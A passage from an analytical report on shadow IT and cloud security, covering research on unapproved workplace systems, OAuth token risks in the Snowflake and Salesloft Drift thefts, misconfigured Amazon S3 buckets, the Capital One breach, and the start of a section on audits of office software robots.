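The percentages measure how many publications mention a cause, not how much shadow IT it produces. Interviewees may find it easier to blame a slow IT department than to admit they haven't read the policy. Vendors' surveys report similar causes, but they may also be biased. *Exploring the Shadows* (Györy, Cleven and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2007 survey of 650 people in Britain and the United States by Blue Prism, a company that became known for office robots. In the survey, 67% said that shadow IT existed in their company, and the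 main reason given was that the IT department could not meet the needs of the business, especially on delivery times. Blue Prism has an interest in that answer because it sells a way to avoid waiting for the IT department.

Figures for the overall extent of shadow IT are weaker still. Klotz and colleagues report that 80% of employees use software that the IT department has not approved, but they cite a trade article and give no sample size. They also cite a press article as evidence that chief information officers underestimate the extent of shadow IT.

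### Gains and losses

Staff often get something useful from the technology they adopt themselves. A third of the publications mention higher productivity, and a quarter mention innovation. In one company, employees built a web platform that helped sales representatives and engineers with construction drawings, schedules and price calculations. It was highly specific to their work, and a central IT department might not have known that anyone needed it. But Klotz and colleagues say that companies realised the expected savings in only a few cases, for example through lower transport costs.

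Security is the most frequently mentioned risk, appearing in a third of the publications. Most of the others are less dramatic. Two departments may keep different versions of the same data, or pay for two tools that do the same thing. A system may also depend on the one employee who built it and wrote nothing down. If that person leaves, the department may be unable to repair the system or explain its results.

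Managers tend to worry more about these risks when they have to deal with the consequences. Klotz and colleagues describe a study of cloud technology based on interviews with ten IT managers and ten business managers. All ten IT managers raised security threats, but only four of the business managers were concerned about them. The business managers mentioned benefits 19 times and threats 6 times, while the IT managers mentioned benefits 9 times and threats 25 times. Twenty interviews can't establish a general rule, but the pattern fits Anderson's and Gordon's arguments about split costs.

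### Governing hidden and open systems

Klotz and colleagues call the systems that a department runs openly *business-managed IT*. A shadow IT spreadsheet becomes business-managed IT when its owner tells the IT department about it. Disclosure doesn't make the spreadsheet's formulas more accurate, but it makes them easier for the organisation to check and correct.

Until an IT department finds a shadow system, it can use only measures that apply to everyone. It can write a policy, train staff, improve the official systems or monitor the network. Each has limits. Staff may find ways around the monitoring, and making them more aware of the risks may not reduce shadow IT. In one study, people who used shadow systems found the official system just as useful as other people did, which casts doubt on whether improving it would help.

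Once the IT department knows about a system, it can assess how critical the system is and how well it works. The organisation can then decide whether to keep the system and, if so, who will run it. Klotz and colleagues suggest handing highly critical systems to the IT department and leaving those with a limited scope to the business. The two can also share the work. For a mobile app, the sales department might decide what the app should do while IT provides the platform and checks its security.

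The organisation therefore depends on staff reporting their systems, or on finding them some other way. Klotz and colleagues note that offering support may encourage staff to ask the IT department for help. Threatening punishment could discourage someone who already has a hidden system from reporting it, because they would risk punishment and gain nothing. An organisation that wants a complete list of systems may have to promise that reporting one won't automatically lead to its closure.

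### The fate of 27 shadow systems

Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020), in *Leaving the Shadow*, studied what happens after an organisation discovers a shadow system. They conducted 35 interviews with 29 people and profiled 27 systems, all from organisations with headquarters in Germany or Switzerland. The table lists the outcomes and the circumstances that usually accompanied them.

| Outcome | Systems | Usual circumstances |
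|---|---|---|
| Closed with no replacement | 4 | Small system, unimportant task, technical faults, and trouble with suppliers or dependence on a few people |
| Replaced by another system | 11 | Similar faults, but a task the organisation still needed |
| Transferred to the IT department | 4 | Sound, widely used system in an organisation with strict IT policies |
| Kept openly by the department | 8 | Sound system, relaxed IT policies, and an IT department that was weak, distant or overloaded |

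It usually took more than one kind of fault for an organisation to shut down a system that staff had adopted without the IT department. A subsidiary of a recycling firm had hired a consultant to provide on-board computers that used satellite positioning to route its trucks. The technology soon became outdated, the consultant had quoted too low a price, and the company writing the software went bankrupt. By the time the IT department became involved, the subsidiary had already fitted the system to its trucks. The firm eventually abandoned it and postponed any replacement until a larger system was ready.

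Replacing a staff-built system sometimes went more smoothly when its builder took part. At an IT services firm, an employee had built a database for planning the firm's own IT projects. Its data structure was chaotic, only the employee understood it, and unreliable data contributed to serious planning failures or near-failures. The firm didn't punish the employee, who helped create the new system and took charge of it. In other cases the IT department imposed a replacement, and the two sides continued to distrust each other.

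Organisations transferred unofficial systems to the IT department when the systems worked well and many people depended on them. For example, a mid-sized bank found an unofficial system that delivered market data to its departments. The bank kept the system and made the IT department responsible for it, partly because its policy was to bring scattered systems under central control.

Registering a system did not necessarily give the IT department much influence over it. At another bank, the marketing department had its own customer management system. The IT department entered it in the official register of applications but could not take it over, because the marketing department blocked the change and kept developing the system with an outside consultant. The IT department still had little say in how the system worked. In a reinsurance company, the IT department left a disaster simulation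 with the department that had built it, mainly because the IT staff lacked the numbers and knowledge to maintain it.

Systems seem to have been harder to discontinue once many people used them. The organisations discontinued only two of the eight widely used systems, compared with 13 of the 19 smaller ones. More people rely on a large system, and it may have more connections to other programs, so removing it causes more disruption. Part of the difference may come from quality, however, since a system that works badly is less likely to attract many users.

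The interviewees chose which systems to discuss, and Fürstenau and colleagues encouraged them to pick critical or revealing cases. Most profiles depend on one person's memory, and each pattern is based on two to five systems. The study therefore can't show how often organisations in general close or keep shadow systems, and it didn't measure whether any of the 27 became safer. *Shadow systems, risk, and shifting power relations in organizations* (2017), an earlier study of a single savings bank by the same three researchers, attributed the persistence of shadow systems to shifts in power between departments, which would be consistent with the marketing department's success.

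### Bans, tolerance and approved substitutes

Györy and colleagues studied how organisations deal with shadow IT. They combined existing surveys and academic literature with one interview at each of ten Swiss and German organisations, usually with the chief information officer. Some organisations tried to control everything centrally, one left most choices to its users, and others mixed the two approaches.

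The strictest measure Györy and colleagues recorded was at a public body with 2,500 users, which dismissed two people in one year for seriously violating security policy by installing their own software. They don't report whether other employees installed less software afterwards. They do say that strict control requires the IT department to anticipate what every part of the business will need. At a car company with 60,000 users, there was one member of IT staff for every 80 users.

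Even the stricter organisations seldom banned everything. Nine of the ten controlled software centrally, but only one did the same for scripts and macros, the small programs that staff write inside tools such as spreadsheets. An employee forbidden to install a planning program could often build one in Excel, with the risk of the errors that Panko describes.

A university department with 150 users and three IT staff was the most tolerant of shadow IT among the ten organisations. Its head of IT called shadow IT the department's main source of innovation, but warned that tolerating it requires skilled, responsible users and costly protection for shared systems. A bank with 22,000 users took a narrower approach. It let staff write scripts, and it set aside a budget to integrate any that became critical to the business. Another company let its designers use Apple computers if they handled security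 and support themselves.

The study's best-known example of an approved substitute comes from Napa County in California. County government employees had begun using their own phones and tablets for work, and regulations required the county to ban the devices or make them compliant. It installed software that gave employees secure access from whatever device they owned. Györy and colleagues report higher productivity, lower costs and continued compliance, but all of this comes from a three-page case study by Good Technology, a vendor of such software. They also conducted part of their own research in the interest of Salesforce, which sells software by subscription and stands to gain if companies give departments more freedom to choose.

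The evidence that bans fail is weak. Klotz and colleagues say only that prohibitions might have limited effects and that employees may bypass the monitoring. They also argue that a complete ban seems unreasonable because it would sacrifice the benefits of shadow IT and could harm motivation and innovation, but a ban could have these drawbacks and still work. They accept that a strict ban may be reasonable for critical processes and in highly regulated businesses.

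The research methods could not have settled whether bans reduce the use of unapproved tools. Of the 107 publications, 45 were case or interview studies, 11 were surveys, 5 were experimental and 22 contained no empirical research. Raković and colleagues, whose review overlaps with this one in subject and period, counted 40 case studies and two experimental papers among their 77. A case study can show how employees got around a ban in one company, but without a comparison group it can't show how many more would have used unapproved tools if there had been no ban. Researchers who look for shadow IT will also tend to find organisations where the rules failed to prevent it, because there is no shadow system to investigate where a ban stopped people from starting one.

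The evidence for tolerating shadow IT or offering approved substitutes is no better. Györy and colleagues found no correlation between how strictly an organisation controlled its technology and the shortcomings that drove its staff to shadow IT, but they studied only ten organisations, too few to rule one out. Napa County had no comparison group either, so its productivity might have risen because employees had newer phones.

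In a fairer test, researchers would introduce a ban in some departments and an approved substitute in others, leave the rest alone for a while, and compare network records from before and after. They would also need to check what staff built in their spreadsheets, in case the forbidden work had moved there.

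## Why did organisations lose track of their cloud software subscriptions?

A ban on installing software has little effect on a program that runs in a web browser. A head of marketing can sign up for a survey tool with a card, and nobody from the IT department has to set anything up.

The payment may also go unnoticed. Suppose five people use a tool that costs $40 each a month. The $200 appears on a card statement among train tickets and lunches. If the company requires approval only for purchases above $250, nobody has to approve the subscription, although it costs $2,400 a year. A free version doesn't appear on the statement. The employee who signed up usually becomes the tool's administrator and decides who gets an account and whether a password is enough to log in. When a colleague leaves, the IT department closes only the accounts it knows about, so an account in a survey tool it doesn't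 know about stays open.

### Clicking "allow"

Staff also connect one service to another, which is even easier than buying a subscription. Most services do this with a standard called OAuth, which lets one program use another on a person's behalf without learning that person's password. Suppose an employee wants a scheduling tool to find free times in a work calendar:

1. The employee clicks a button in the scheduling tool, which sends the browser to the calendar provider with a list of the permissions it wants.
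2. The employee signs in to the calendar provider, using MFA if the company requires it, and sees the list. It might include reading the calendar, adding events and reading email.
3. The employee clicks "allow", and the provider sends the browser back to the scheduling tool with a code that works once and soon expires.
4. The tool's servers exchange the code for an access token, a string of characters that the provider accepts in place of a login. Access tokens often last about an hour.
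5. If the tool has asked for lasting access, the provider also issues a refresh token. The tool uses it to get a new access token whenever the old one expires, without involving the employee.

The tool can then read whatever the employee approved, as long as the employee has access to it. That might be one region's customers for a salesperson, or every record in the system for an administrator. Permission to read email normally covers old messages as well as new ones.

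A refresh token can keep working for months or years, often even after the password changes, because the provider checks the token instead of the password. Some providers do cancel certain tokens when a password changes. MFA doesn't protect the token, because the provider asks for a second proof of identity only when a person signs in. Anyone who copies a working access token can usually use it from another computer.

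If the company closes a departing employee's account with the calendar provider, the token normally stops working. But companies often connect important tools through a shared or administrator account, which stays open after the person who clicked "allow" has left. To end the connection, somebody has to know that the permission exists and revoke it at the provider.

### Counting applications

Published averages for the number of applications per organisation range from about 100 to more than 1,400. These figures come from vendors that study their own customers and count different things.

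Okta, which sells a login service, counts the applications that customers connect to it. Its average was 93 per customer in 2024 and 101 in 2025. Zylo, which sells software for managing subscriptions, finds applications mainly through payment and expense records, and reported an average of 275 in 2025. Skyhigh Networks, a security vendor, used network traffic records to count 1,427 cloud services per organisation in late 2016.

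Okta's method misses any tool that staff log in to separately, such as the marketing department's survey tool. Zylo's method, which uses payment records, should find that tool if someone paid for it. But it misses free tools and can count subscriptions that nobody uses any more. Network records can reveal free tools, but they also pick up consumer websites and services that one person opened once. The vendors' customers also differ in size, so the method doesn't explain the whole difference.

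Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Okta's average would rise if customers bought more applications, but it would also rise if they connected more of their existing applications to Okta, which would mean they were gaining control of their subscriptions. Zylo's figure is probably the closest of the three to the number of subscriptions a company pays for. None of the three measures connections between applications, and 100 applications can form 4,950 pairs.

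### The Snowflake thefts

Snowflake is a cloud service where companies store and analyse large amounts of data. According to Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions* (2024), criminals learned at the end of 2023 that many large companies kept sensitive customer data there, protected by little more than a username and password. They searched criminal markets for Snowflake logins and began using them.

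Infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords from infected computers, had captured most of the logins. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated the thefts and found no evidence that anyone had broken into Snowflake itself. The oldest password the thieves used came from an infection in November 2020, according to its *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025). In several cases, the infected computer belonged to a contractor who also used it for games and pirated software. Contractors often work for several clients, so one infected computer can expose more than one company.

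Three controls could have stopped a thief who had only a password: MFA, which requires a second proof of identity; a password change, which makes the stolen one useless; and a network rule that refuses logins from unfamiliar places. iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments* quotes Mandiant's finding that the affected customers did not require MFA or restrict logins to trusted locations. Many had not changed the passwords for as long as four years. At least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had already had a password exposed, according to Mandiant, quoted by The Stack, so some customers might have found their passwords for sale by searching for them.

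In April 2024, Mandiant found stolen records and traced them to a Snowflake customer. It contacted Snowflake in May after finding signs of a wider campaign, and warned the public in June (Coker, 2026, *Canadian Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Snowflake Extortion Campaign*). At the time, Mandiant thought the thieves might have reached about 165 organisations. The figure became firmer in August 2026, when Connor Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty to computer fraud and related crimes. In *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*, the U.S. Justice Department put the number of customers compromised between February and October 2024 at 165 or more.

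The thieves collected over $2.5 million in ransoms, and the companies lost over $9.5 million. Those losses averaged about $58,000 across 165 companies, which is little for a large business, although the total may omit some costs, such as lost reputation. It also excludes losses to the companies' own customers, at least 100 million people, whose stolen data included bank details, passport numbers and social security numbers. Anderson and Gordon would expect companies to underinvest in security when so much of the harm falls on others.

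The customers' administrators could have set up MFA and network rules. Snowflake could have required them but left the choice to its customers. In June 2024 it was still developing a plan to require such controls, and it later made MFA compulsory. Mandiant identified the missing settings but didn't explain why each customer lacked them. In some companies, the database staff and the security team may each have assumed that the other was responsible for logins.

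These companies probably knew they used Snowflake, since they had put some of their most valuable data in it. To reveal the problem, an inventory of subscriptions would have needed to record how people logged in to each one, as well as its name.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is a chat program that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It is owned by Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records, so Salesloft held OAuth tokens that let it read data belonging to hundreds of companies.

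Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* quotes these findings from Salesloft, which had hired Mandiant to investigate. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft did not explain how the intruder had entered the GitHub account.

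The thefts from Salesforce customers ran from at least 8 August to at least 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, based on Google's investigation. The thief counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a company's Salesforce system, copied records with queries, and then searched the copies for passwords, Amazon access keys and Snowflake tokens. People sometimes include such secrets when they ask a supplier for technical help, so a theft from one company could open the systems of its customers. The thief also deleted the query jobs, but the logs remained, so companies could still check what had happened.

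On 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token. Salesforce also removed Drift from its marketplace. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. By 28 August, Google had found that the thief had also used Drift Email tokens to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, an upper estimate of exposure rather than a count of confirmed thefts.

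MFA on employees' logins would not have stopped this, because the thief never had to log in as an employee. Several companies held the controls that could have helped. Salesloft could have protected the tokens better. Its customers could have given Drift access to fewer records, limited the network addresses from which it could connect, or disconnected it. Salesforce could cancel the tokens and eventually helped to do so.

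Most customers had little reason to act before August. They had approved the connection so that Drift could exchange data with Salesforce, and it was working as intended. They couldn't see that an intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account since March. They could have asked whether a chat program needed to read support cases, but restricting a connection takes work and may break a feature that the sales team uses.

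### Discovery tools and central purchasing

To find applications that the IT department has missed, discovery tools search payment records, login records, network traffic or lists of OAuth permissions. They almost certainly improve visibility, since every genuine find makes the list more complete. But the vendors' counts of applications found don't show how many the tools still miss, or whether their customers have fewer thefts.

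The Drift thefts show how a good list of connected services can speed up the response. Larsen and colleagues told customers to review every service they had connected to Drift, check each for intrusions and replace the credentials. A company that already had a list could start immediately. Elastic, a software company, reports that it began investigating because it knew it used Drift, although nobody had notified it of a problem. It found that its Salesforce data was unaffected, but that the thief might have had access to one email account through Drift Email.

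A company also needs to know which of its suppliers use the affected product. The security company Sophos (2025) checked three suppliers that had connections to Drift. Two were unaffected, and Sophos was still waiting to hear about the third when it published its statement.

Under central purchasing, staff must buy software through one office, which can spot duplicate subscriptions and ask how people will log in before the company pays. It will miss free tools, and it may miss connections between services the company already has, because these may not involve a purchase. Large companies probably bought Snowflake through their normal purchasing process, which evidently didn't ensure that anyone set up MFA.

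A purchasing office can also make sure that the company shuts down products it no longer needs. Secureworks, a security company that Sophos had acquired, closed its Drift system and all the associated connections in April 2025, four months before the thefts. Whatever its reason, this left no connection for the thief to use. But we can't tell from one company how much central purchasing reduces theft in general.

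### Single sign-on and limits on connections

With single sign-on, employees log in once to a central service, which confirms their identity to other applications. The company can require MFA there and close the central account when someone leaves. Single sign-on also produces a record of which applications people use. However, single sign-on covers only the applications the company has connected to it, and a connected application may still accept an old password.

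The Snowflake thefts are reasonably good evidence for the MFA part of this. A stolen password alone isn't enough to pass an MFA check, and Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the thieves specifically looked for accounts that did not enforce MFA. On its own, the victims' lack of MFA would prove little, because most other Snowflake customers might have lacked it too. Some infostealers can get around MFA by also copying the browser files that keep a person logged in. Mandiant recommends making those files expire as well as using MFA.

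Single sign-on also makes the central account more valuable to a thief. Mandiant describes a group that phoned companies' service desks and persuaded staff to reset passwords and MFA. In one technique, the group assigned a stolen account to every application connected to single sign-on, extending the break-in to the company's SaaS subscriptions. In January 2026 guidance on similar thefts, Google advised companies to revoke sessions and OAuth permissions in both the central login service and the individual applications. Disabling the central account may leave some of those permissions working.

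Companies can also stop staff from approving new connections, or let them approve only products that the IT department has reviewed. This should reduce the number of tokens and give the company a record of each one. But it also makes staff wait for reviews, and slow approval is one reason they go around the IT department. There seems to be no good comparison of thefts at companies with and without such limits.

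Drift might still have passed a review, because it was a commercial product that Salesforce offered in its own marketplace and several security companies used it. The access Drift was given mattered more than whether it had been approved. Sophos used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, and said that this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. That is the company's own assessment of a single case, but the reasoning is sound, because a thief can't use an access token that was never issued. When Salesforce later restored its connection to Salesloft's other software, it kept Drift disabled, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This protected every Salesforce customer that had connected Drift, including any that had forgotten about it.

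## Why was so much cloud data left open to the public?

Salesforce could disconnect Drift for all its customers at once because it ran the platform Drift connected to. Cloud providers have similar power over the storage they rent out, but they let customers make most of the decisions about who can access it.

Providers call this division of duties *shared responsibility*. The provider protects the buildings, the machines and the software that runs the service. The customer decides what data to store and who can read it. The customer's other duties depend on the product. A company that rents a bare server must also install security updates on it, while a company that rents only storage leaves updates to the provider. In both cases the customer sets the access rules.

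Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3) stores files in named containers called buckets. In 2013 the security firm Rapid7 checked 12,328 buckets and found that anyone could list the contents of 1,951 of them. According to ITPro's *AWS S3 problems*, Amazon replied that buckets are not public by default and that customers have complete control over sharing. Under shared responsibility, Amazon could keep all its promises while a customer's files were open to the public.

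### Overlapping permissions

A new bucket gives access only to its owner. Continella, Polino and colleagues, in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, describe the settings that could change this in 2018:

- The bucket has an access control list, which can let other people list its files or add new ones.
- Each file has its own access control list, so a file can be public in a bucket that is not.
- The bucket can also have a policy, a piece of code whose rules may cover many files at once, such as everything in a folder.
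- The company can attach further policies to its own users and programs.

In general, a stranger's request succeeds if either an access control list or the bucket's policy allows it, and no policy forbids it. An administrator therefore has to check several settings to be sure that a file is private, and a mistake in one of them can make it public.

The permissions are easy to misread. One option grants access to "authenticated users", which means anyone with an Amazon cloud account, including people outside the company. Another lets people change the access control list. Continella and colleagues found 3,446 buckets that let strangers do this, including 101 that did not otherwise let strangers read their files. An attacker could have granted themselves access, copied everything and restored the old permissions.

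### Twilio's temporary change

Twilio sells tools that companies use to add calls and messages to their software. It kept a JavaScript file in an S3 bucket for customers' applications to load. The file had to be publicly readable, but only Twilio should have been able to change it.

Twilio's *Incident Report* (2020) explains how that protection disappeared. When Twilio set up the folder in 2015, outsiders could not write to it. Five months later, staff loosened its permissions while trying to fix a build system, the software that assembles finished programs. They solved the problem but did not properly reset the permissions, so for more than four years anyone on the internet could have replaced the file.

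On 19 July 2020 somebody altered Twilio's file so that users' browsers loaded an address associated with malicious advertising. Twilio received an alert about eight hours later and restored the original just over an hour after that, although some browsers may have kept the altered copy for another day.

The private default had worked as intended, but Twilio lost that protection during a routine repair. Nobody has a reason to recheck a permission that is too loose, because everything still works, whereas one that is too strict soon breaks something and draws complaints. Mistakes can also spread when people copy settings. When Twilio checked its other buckets, it found more with improper write permissions, including a backup that had inherited the faulty policy. A bucket of customer records could be exposed in the same way, though strangers would then read the files instead of replacing one.

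### Guessing bucket names

To measure how common these mistakes are, researchers first have to find the buckets. Amazon doesn't publish a directory of them, so they have to know or guess each bucket's name.

Between February and June 2018, Continella and colleagues tested nearly 8.8 million possible bucket names. They generated most of them from short combinations of characters and altered dictionary words, and took the rest from popular websites and records of internet address lookups. They found 240,461 real buckets. Anyone could list the files in 14.2% of them, read at least some files in 11.4%, and add files in 2.7%. To avoid opening private files, the researchers checked only whether the server would supply them. They tested whether they could add files by uploading a note that explained the problem and how to fix it.

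Many of the public buckets were probably meant to be public. More than half of the files in them were .jpg images, which websites often keep in public buckets. Public write access is harder to justify. The researchers found 191 websites that loaded material from buckets that strangers could alter, or from deleted buckets whose names strangers could claim.

In *Stratosphere*, Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) argued that earlier scans had missed many vulnerable buckets because these tend to have longer, more complicated names. They collected real names, mostly from address lookups recorded between October 2019 and June 2020, and used them to train programs adapted from password cracking. Their most successful program split each name into parts, such as a word, a hyphen and a number. It counted how often each pattern and each part occurred, then combined them into new names. After seeing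 "acme-backup-2019" and "zenith-logs-2020", for example, it might try "acme-logs-2020". About one guess in 50 matched a real bucket.

Adding buckets from other sources brought the collection to 2.1 million at Amazon, Google and the Chinese provider Alibaba. Anyone could list the files in about 173,000 of them. Cable and colleagues give this as 13%, but it is about 8% of 2.1 million. Of the public buckets, 10.6% contained files whose names suggested sensitive material. These included 683,000 copies of databases and 14,400 private keys. The researchers did not open the files, so some may have been test files.

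The share of public buckets was 16% in Rapid7's sample, 14% in the 2018 sample and 8% in the Stratosphere collection. Each team found its buckets differently, and the Stratosphere collection included two more providers, so the decline doesn't show that customers were becoming more careful.

Cable and colleagues concluded that Amazon's problem was getting worse. They counted a bucket as vulnerable if strangers could add files, delete them or change the bucket's permissions. Among Amazon's public buckets, those created or last updated within the past year were about four times as likely to be vulnerable as those from ten years earlier, and 1.6 times as likely as those from five years earlier.

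The comparison covers only the quarter or so of Amazon's public buckets whose permissions anyone could read, and their owners may have been less careful than others. It also comes from a single period of scanning. Owners of older buckets have had more time to fix or delete them, so the old buckets that remain could look safer even if customers made mistakes at the same rate every year. But that should have affected Google's buckets too, and they showed no such pattern, so something particular to Amazon or its customers was probably also involved.

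### Who looks for open storage

An open bucket does no harm if nobody finds it. In *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*, Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues (2023) set up decoy buckets on S3 to learn who was looking. On 18 February 2022 they opened 112 buckets containing invented data, such as a client list with false social security numbers, and left them up for six months. Some had random names, while others combined an organisation's name with a common word, as in "teslaproduction".

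A stranger listed the files in one of the buckets within 40 minutes. Over the six months, 6,567 internet addresses tried at least one operation. Buckets named after companies attracted an average of 195 addresses each, compared with about one for the control buckets. Most visitors only checked whether a bucket existed or listed its files. Just over 700 addresses tried to download something, and the first successful download came after 27 days.

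Visitors also uploaded 206 files. Most were empty, but the researchers found four different malicious files across 16 buckets, including one designed to give an attacker control of a computer. Two different files contained warnings to the owner that the bucket was public.

Downloading a file doesn't prove bad intent, since some people search for open buckets to report them, sometimes for a reward. So in October 2022 the researchers opened another 120 decoys named after 60 large US companies and left them open for a month. Each contained a document with login details for a server the researchers controlled. The password in the document changed every hour, so they could match each login attempt to the download it came from. Eight visitors used the details and made more than 3,000 attempts in total, none of which succeeded.

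Decoy buckets named after companies that invite reports of security faults drew visitors from an average of 18 addresses each, compared with 11 for other companies. People seeking rewards for reporting faults may account for some of the difference. The decoys don't measure what share of real open buckets criminals have stolen from, but they show that a well-known company can't rely on nobody looking.

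### Warnings to owners

Some strangers who found writable buckets left a file inside to warn the owner. Cable and colleagues identified 7,475 such messages in 4,769 public buckets, almost all of them at Amazon. When they checked public buckets again a month after first scanning them, those that had received a warning in 2020 were 1.3 times as likely to have become private or disappeared as public buckets last updated that year.

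This is weak evidence that the warnings worked, because the warned owners were not a random sample. Every warned bucket was writable, which is usually a mistake, while the comparison group probably included many buckets that were public on purpose and that their owners had no reason to close. The warned buckets might therefore have closed more often even without a warning. For warnings sent in 2019 or before, the pattern reversed, and warned buckets were up to seven times less likely to close than unwarned ones, perhaps because the owners who were going to respond had already done so.

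The owners of 46% of the buckets kept uploading files, in some cases for years, after a stranger had written files to the same bucket. Cable and colleagues infer that the owners had not noticed the stranger's files. That seems likely, because a program that saves a log to a bucket every night doesn't read the other files there.

Direct messages worked somewhat better, though the sample was very small. In December 2019 the researchers tried to report ten buckets that exposed sensitive material. They received six replies, and five of the ten buckets later became private. The organisers of a software conference that had exposed thousands of travel documents replied the same day, closed the bucket and searched for similar mistakes. A property management company said it knew about the problem but left its bucket public.

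Amazon was better placed to send warnings because it knew who owned each bucket, and in July 2017 it emailed the owners of public ones. Cable and colleagues found a dip in the share of vulnerable buckets dating from 2017 and 2018, which they link to a new Amazon tool for detecting exposed data and a series of articles on its security blog. Amazon's emails went out around the same time, so any of the three might have helped. The share began to rise again within a year.

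Amazon's later warnings were patchy. Cable and colleagues opened decoys in October 2020, and the first unsolicited visit came within a day, but Amazon took four months to send a warning. In the October 2022 experiment, Amazon sent a warning after nine days, but it covered only two of the 120 buckets.

### The Capital One breach

In 2019 an intruder copied data on about 106 million people from Capital One, a large US bank that rented storage from Amazon. The intruder used a server that had permission to read the bank's storage buckets, which were not open to the public.

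A program on a cloud server often needs to use other services, such as a storage bucket. Amazon's metadata service gives the program temporary credentials for this, so developers don't have to store a long-lived credential on the server, where a thief might copy it. The program requests the temporary credentials from an internal address that outside computers can't reach directly. The service originally answered any simple web request from the server without checking why the server had sent it.

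That becomes dangerous if an outsider can make the server send requests. Many servers routinely fetch web pages or pass traffic to other machines. If such a server accepts any address, an outsider can give it the internal address of the metadata service. The server then requests its own credentials and returns them to the outsider as it would a web page.

An FBI agent described the attack on Capital One in court papers (Martini, 2019, *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*). A misconfigured firewall let outside commands reach and run on a server. One command obtained the credentials of an account the server used. The intruder used these to list more than 700 folders or buckets and copy the contents of some of them. The copied files included about 120,000 social security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. The credentials were temporary, but this made little difference because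 the intruder could request new ones at any time.

The intruder copied the data on 22 March 2019. Capital One's logs recorded the copying and also showed the account listing buckets, which it did not normally do. But the bank discovered the theft only after a stranger emailed on 17 July, 117 days later, to report that some of its data seemed to be on GitHub. In terms of GAO's three kinds of fault, the bank had a log but failed to act on it.

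Other customers had made the same mistake with their firewalls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) alleged that the intruder, former Amazon cloud employee Paige Thompson, had scanned for such servers and stolen data from more than 30 organisations, including a state agency and a university. A jury convicted Thompson in 2022.

Amazon released a safer version of the metadata service in November 2019, less than four months after the breach became public. A program must first use a different type of request to obtain a token, then include the token when it asks for credentials. A server that only passes on simple web requests usually can't do this. Security researchers had described the weakness years earlier, but withdrawing the original version would have broken a lot of customers' software, so Amazon offered both versions and let customers choose. The timing suggests,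 but doesn't prove, that the breach made the change more urgent.

The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), traced the failure back to the original move to the cloud. Its *Consent Order* (2020) found that Capital One had not established effective ways to assess the risks before it began moving its systems in about 2015. Internal auditors then missed numerous weaknesses, and the board did not hold managers to account for some of the weaknesses the auditors did report. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings. It paid an $80 million penalty (Fortune, *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach*, 2020), or about 75 cents for each of the 106 million people affected. The bank carried on with its move to the cloud, and the OCC later lifted the order, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data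 breach*.

### Careless customers or a confusing product?

ITPro's article on the 2013 scan blamed the customers. It argued that buckets were private by default, so somebody must have chosen to open them, and that Amazon had published instructions for protecting data. Six years later, Business Insider's *Amazon's cloud was at the heart of the big Capital One hack* also reported that Amazon did not seem to be at fault.

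Some customers clearly deserve much of the blame. The property management company knew its documents were exposed and left them that way. Capital One gave a server access to far more data than a firewall normally needs, and its managers had several years to find the weaknesses. But many owners who supposedly ignored warnings may never have seen them, because the messages were among their stored files.

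Cable and colleagues put more of the blame on Amazon's complicated permissions. Amazon offered more than 100 separate permissions and Google offered 14, while Alibaba offered only three settings for a bucket. The table gives their results for buckets whose permissions anyone could read.

| Provider | Public buckets checked | Let anyone add files | Private buckets checked | Let anyone change permissions |
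|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 25,587 | 13.4% | 11,753 | 5.4% |
| Google | 13,539 | 6.0% | 114,817 | 0% |
| Alibaba | 123 | 56.9% | 92 | 0% |

The last column is the best evidence against Amazon's design. It counts 636 Amazon buckets where strangers couldn't list the files but could have changed the permissions to let themselves do so. A customer who saw that strangers couldn't list the files could reasonably have believed the bucket was private. Cable and colleagues found no such buckets at Google or Alibaba, and Alibaba's three settings made the mistake impossible.

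The figures for adding files are less clear. Alibaba had the simplest system and by far the highest rate, so simplicity alone doesn't stop customers from choosing an unsafe setting. But the Alibaba figure comes from only 123 buckets, about 0.5% of its public ones. The providers may also attract different customers, which could explain some of the difference between Amazon and Google.

Customers' mistakes and the product's design both contributed, but the design was easier to correct. Thousands of customers would each have to find and fix their settings, and avoid the same mistake the next time they repaired something in a hurry. Amazon could make the mistake harder for all of them with one change, as it later did with its default settings. It had less reason to do so early on, because most of the losses fell on its customers and the people whose data they held, and a stricter product might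 have broken websites that relied on public files.

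## What did auditors find in programmes of office software robots?

Inspectors general, the independent auditors of US federal agencies, found serious gaps in the bot programmes of the General Services Administration, the housing department and the tax agency. Many owners of public cloud storage buckets didn't know anything was wrong, but organisations that use office robots have less excuse because they usually commission the bots, approve them and decide what they can access.

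The three audited agencies are not a representative sample of firms. GSA's auditors chose to examine its bot programme because of the risks bots pose, and private companies seldom publish their internal audits. A typical firm might supervise its bots better than these agencies did. It might also have no written rules for bots, so an auditor would find no violations of them.

### How a bot gets its access

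To build a bot, a developer records or writes out the steps an employee takes, such as opening an email, copying an invoice number and pasting it into the accounts system. The bot repeats these steps through the same screens, so nobody has to change the accounts system. But the bot needs a login, and it may stop working when somebody redesigns a screen.

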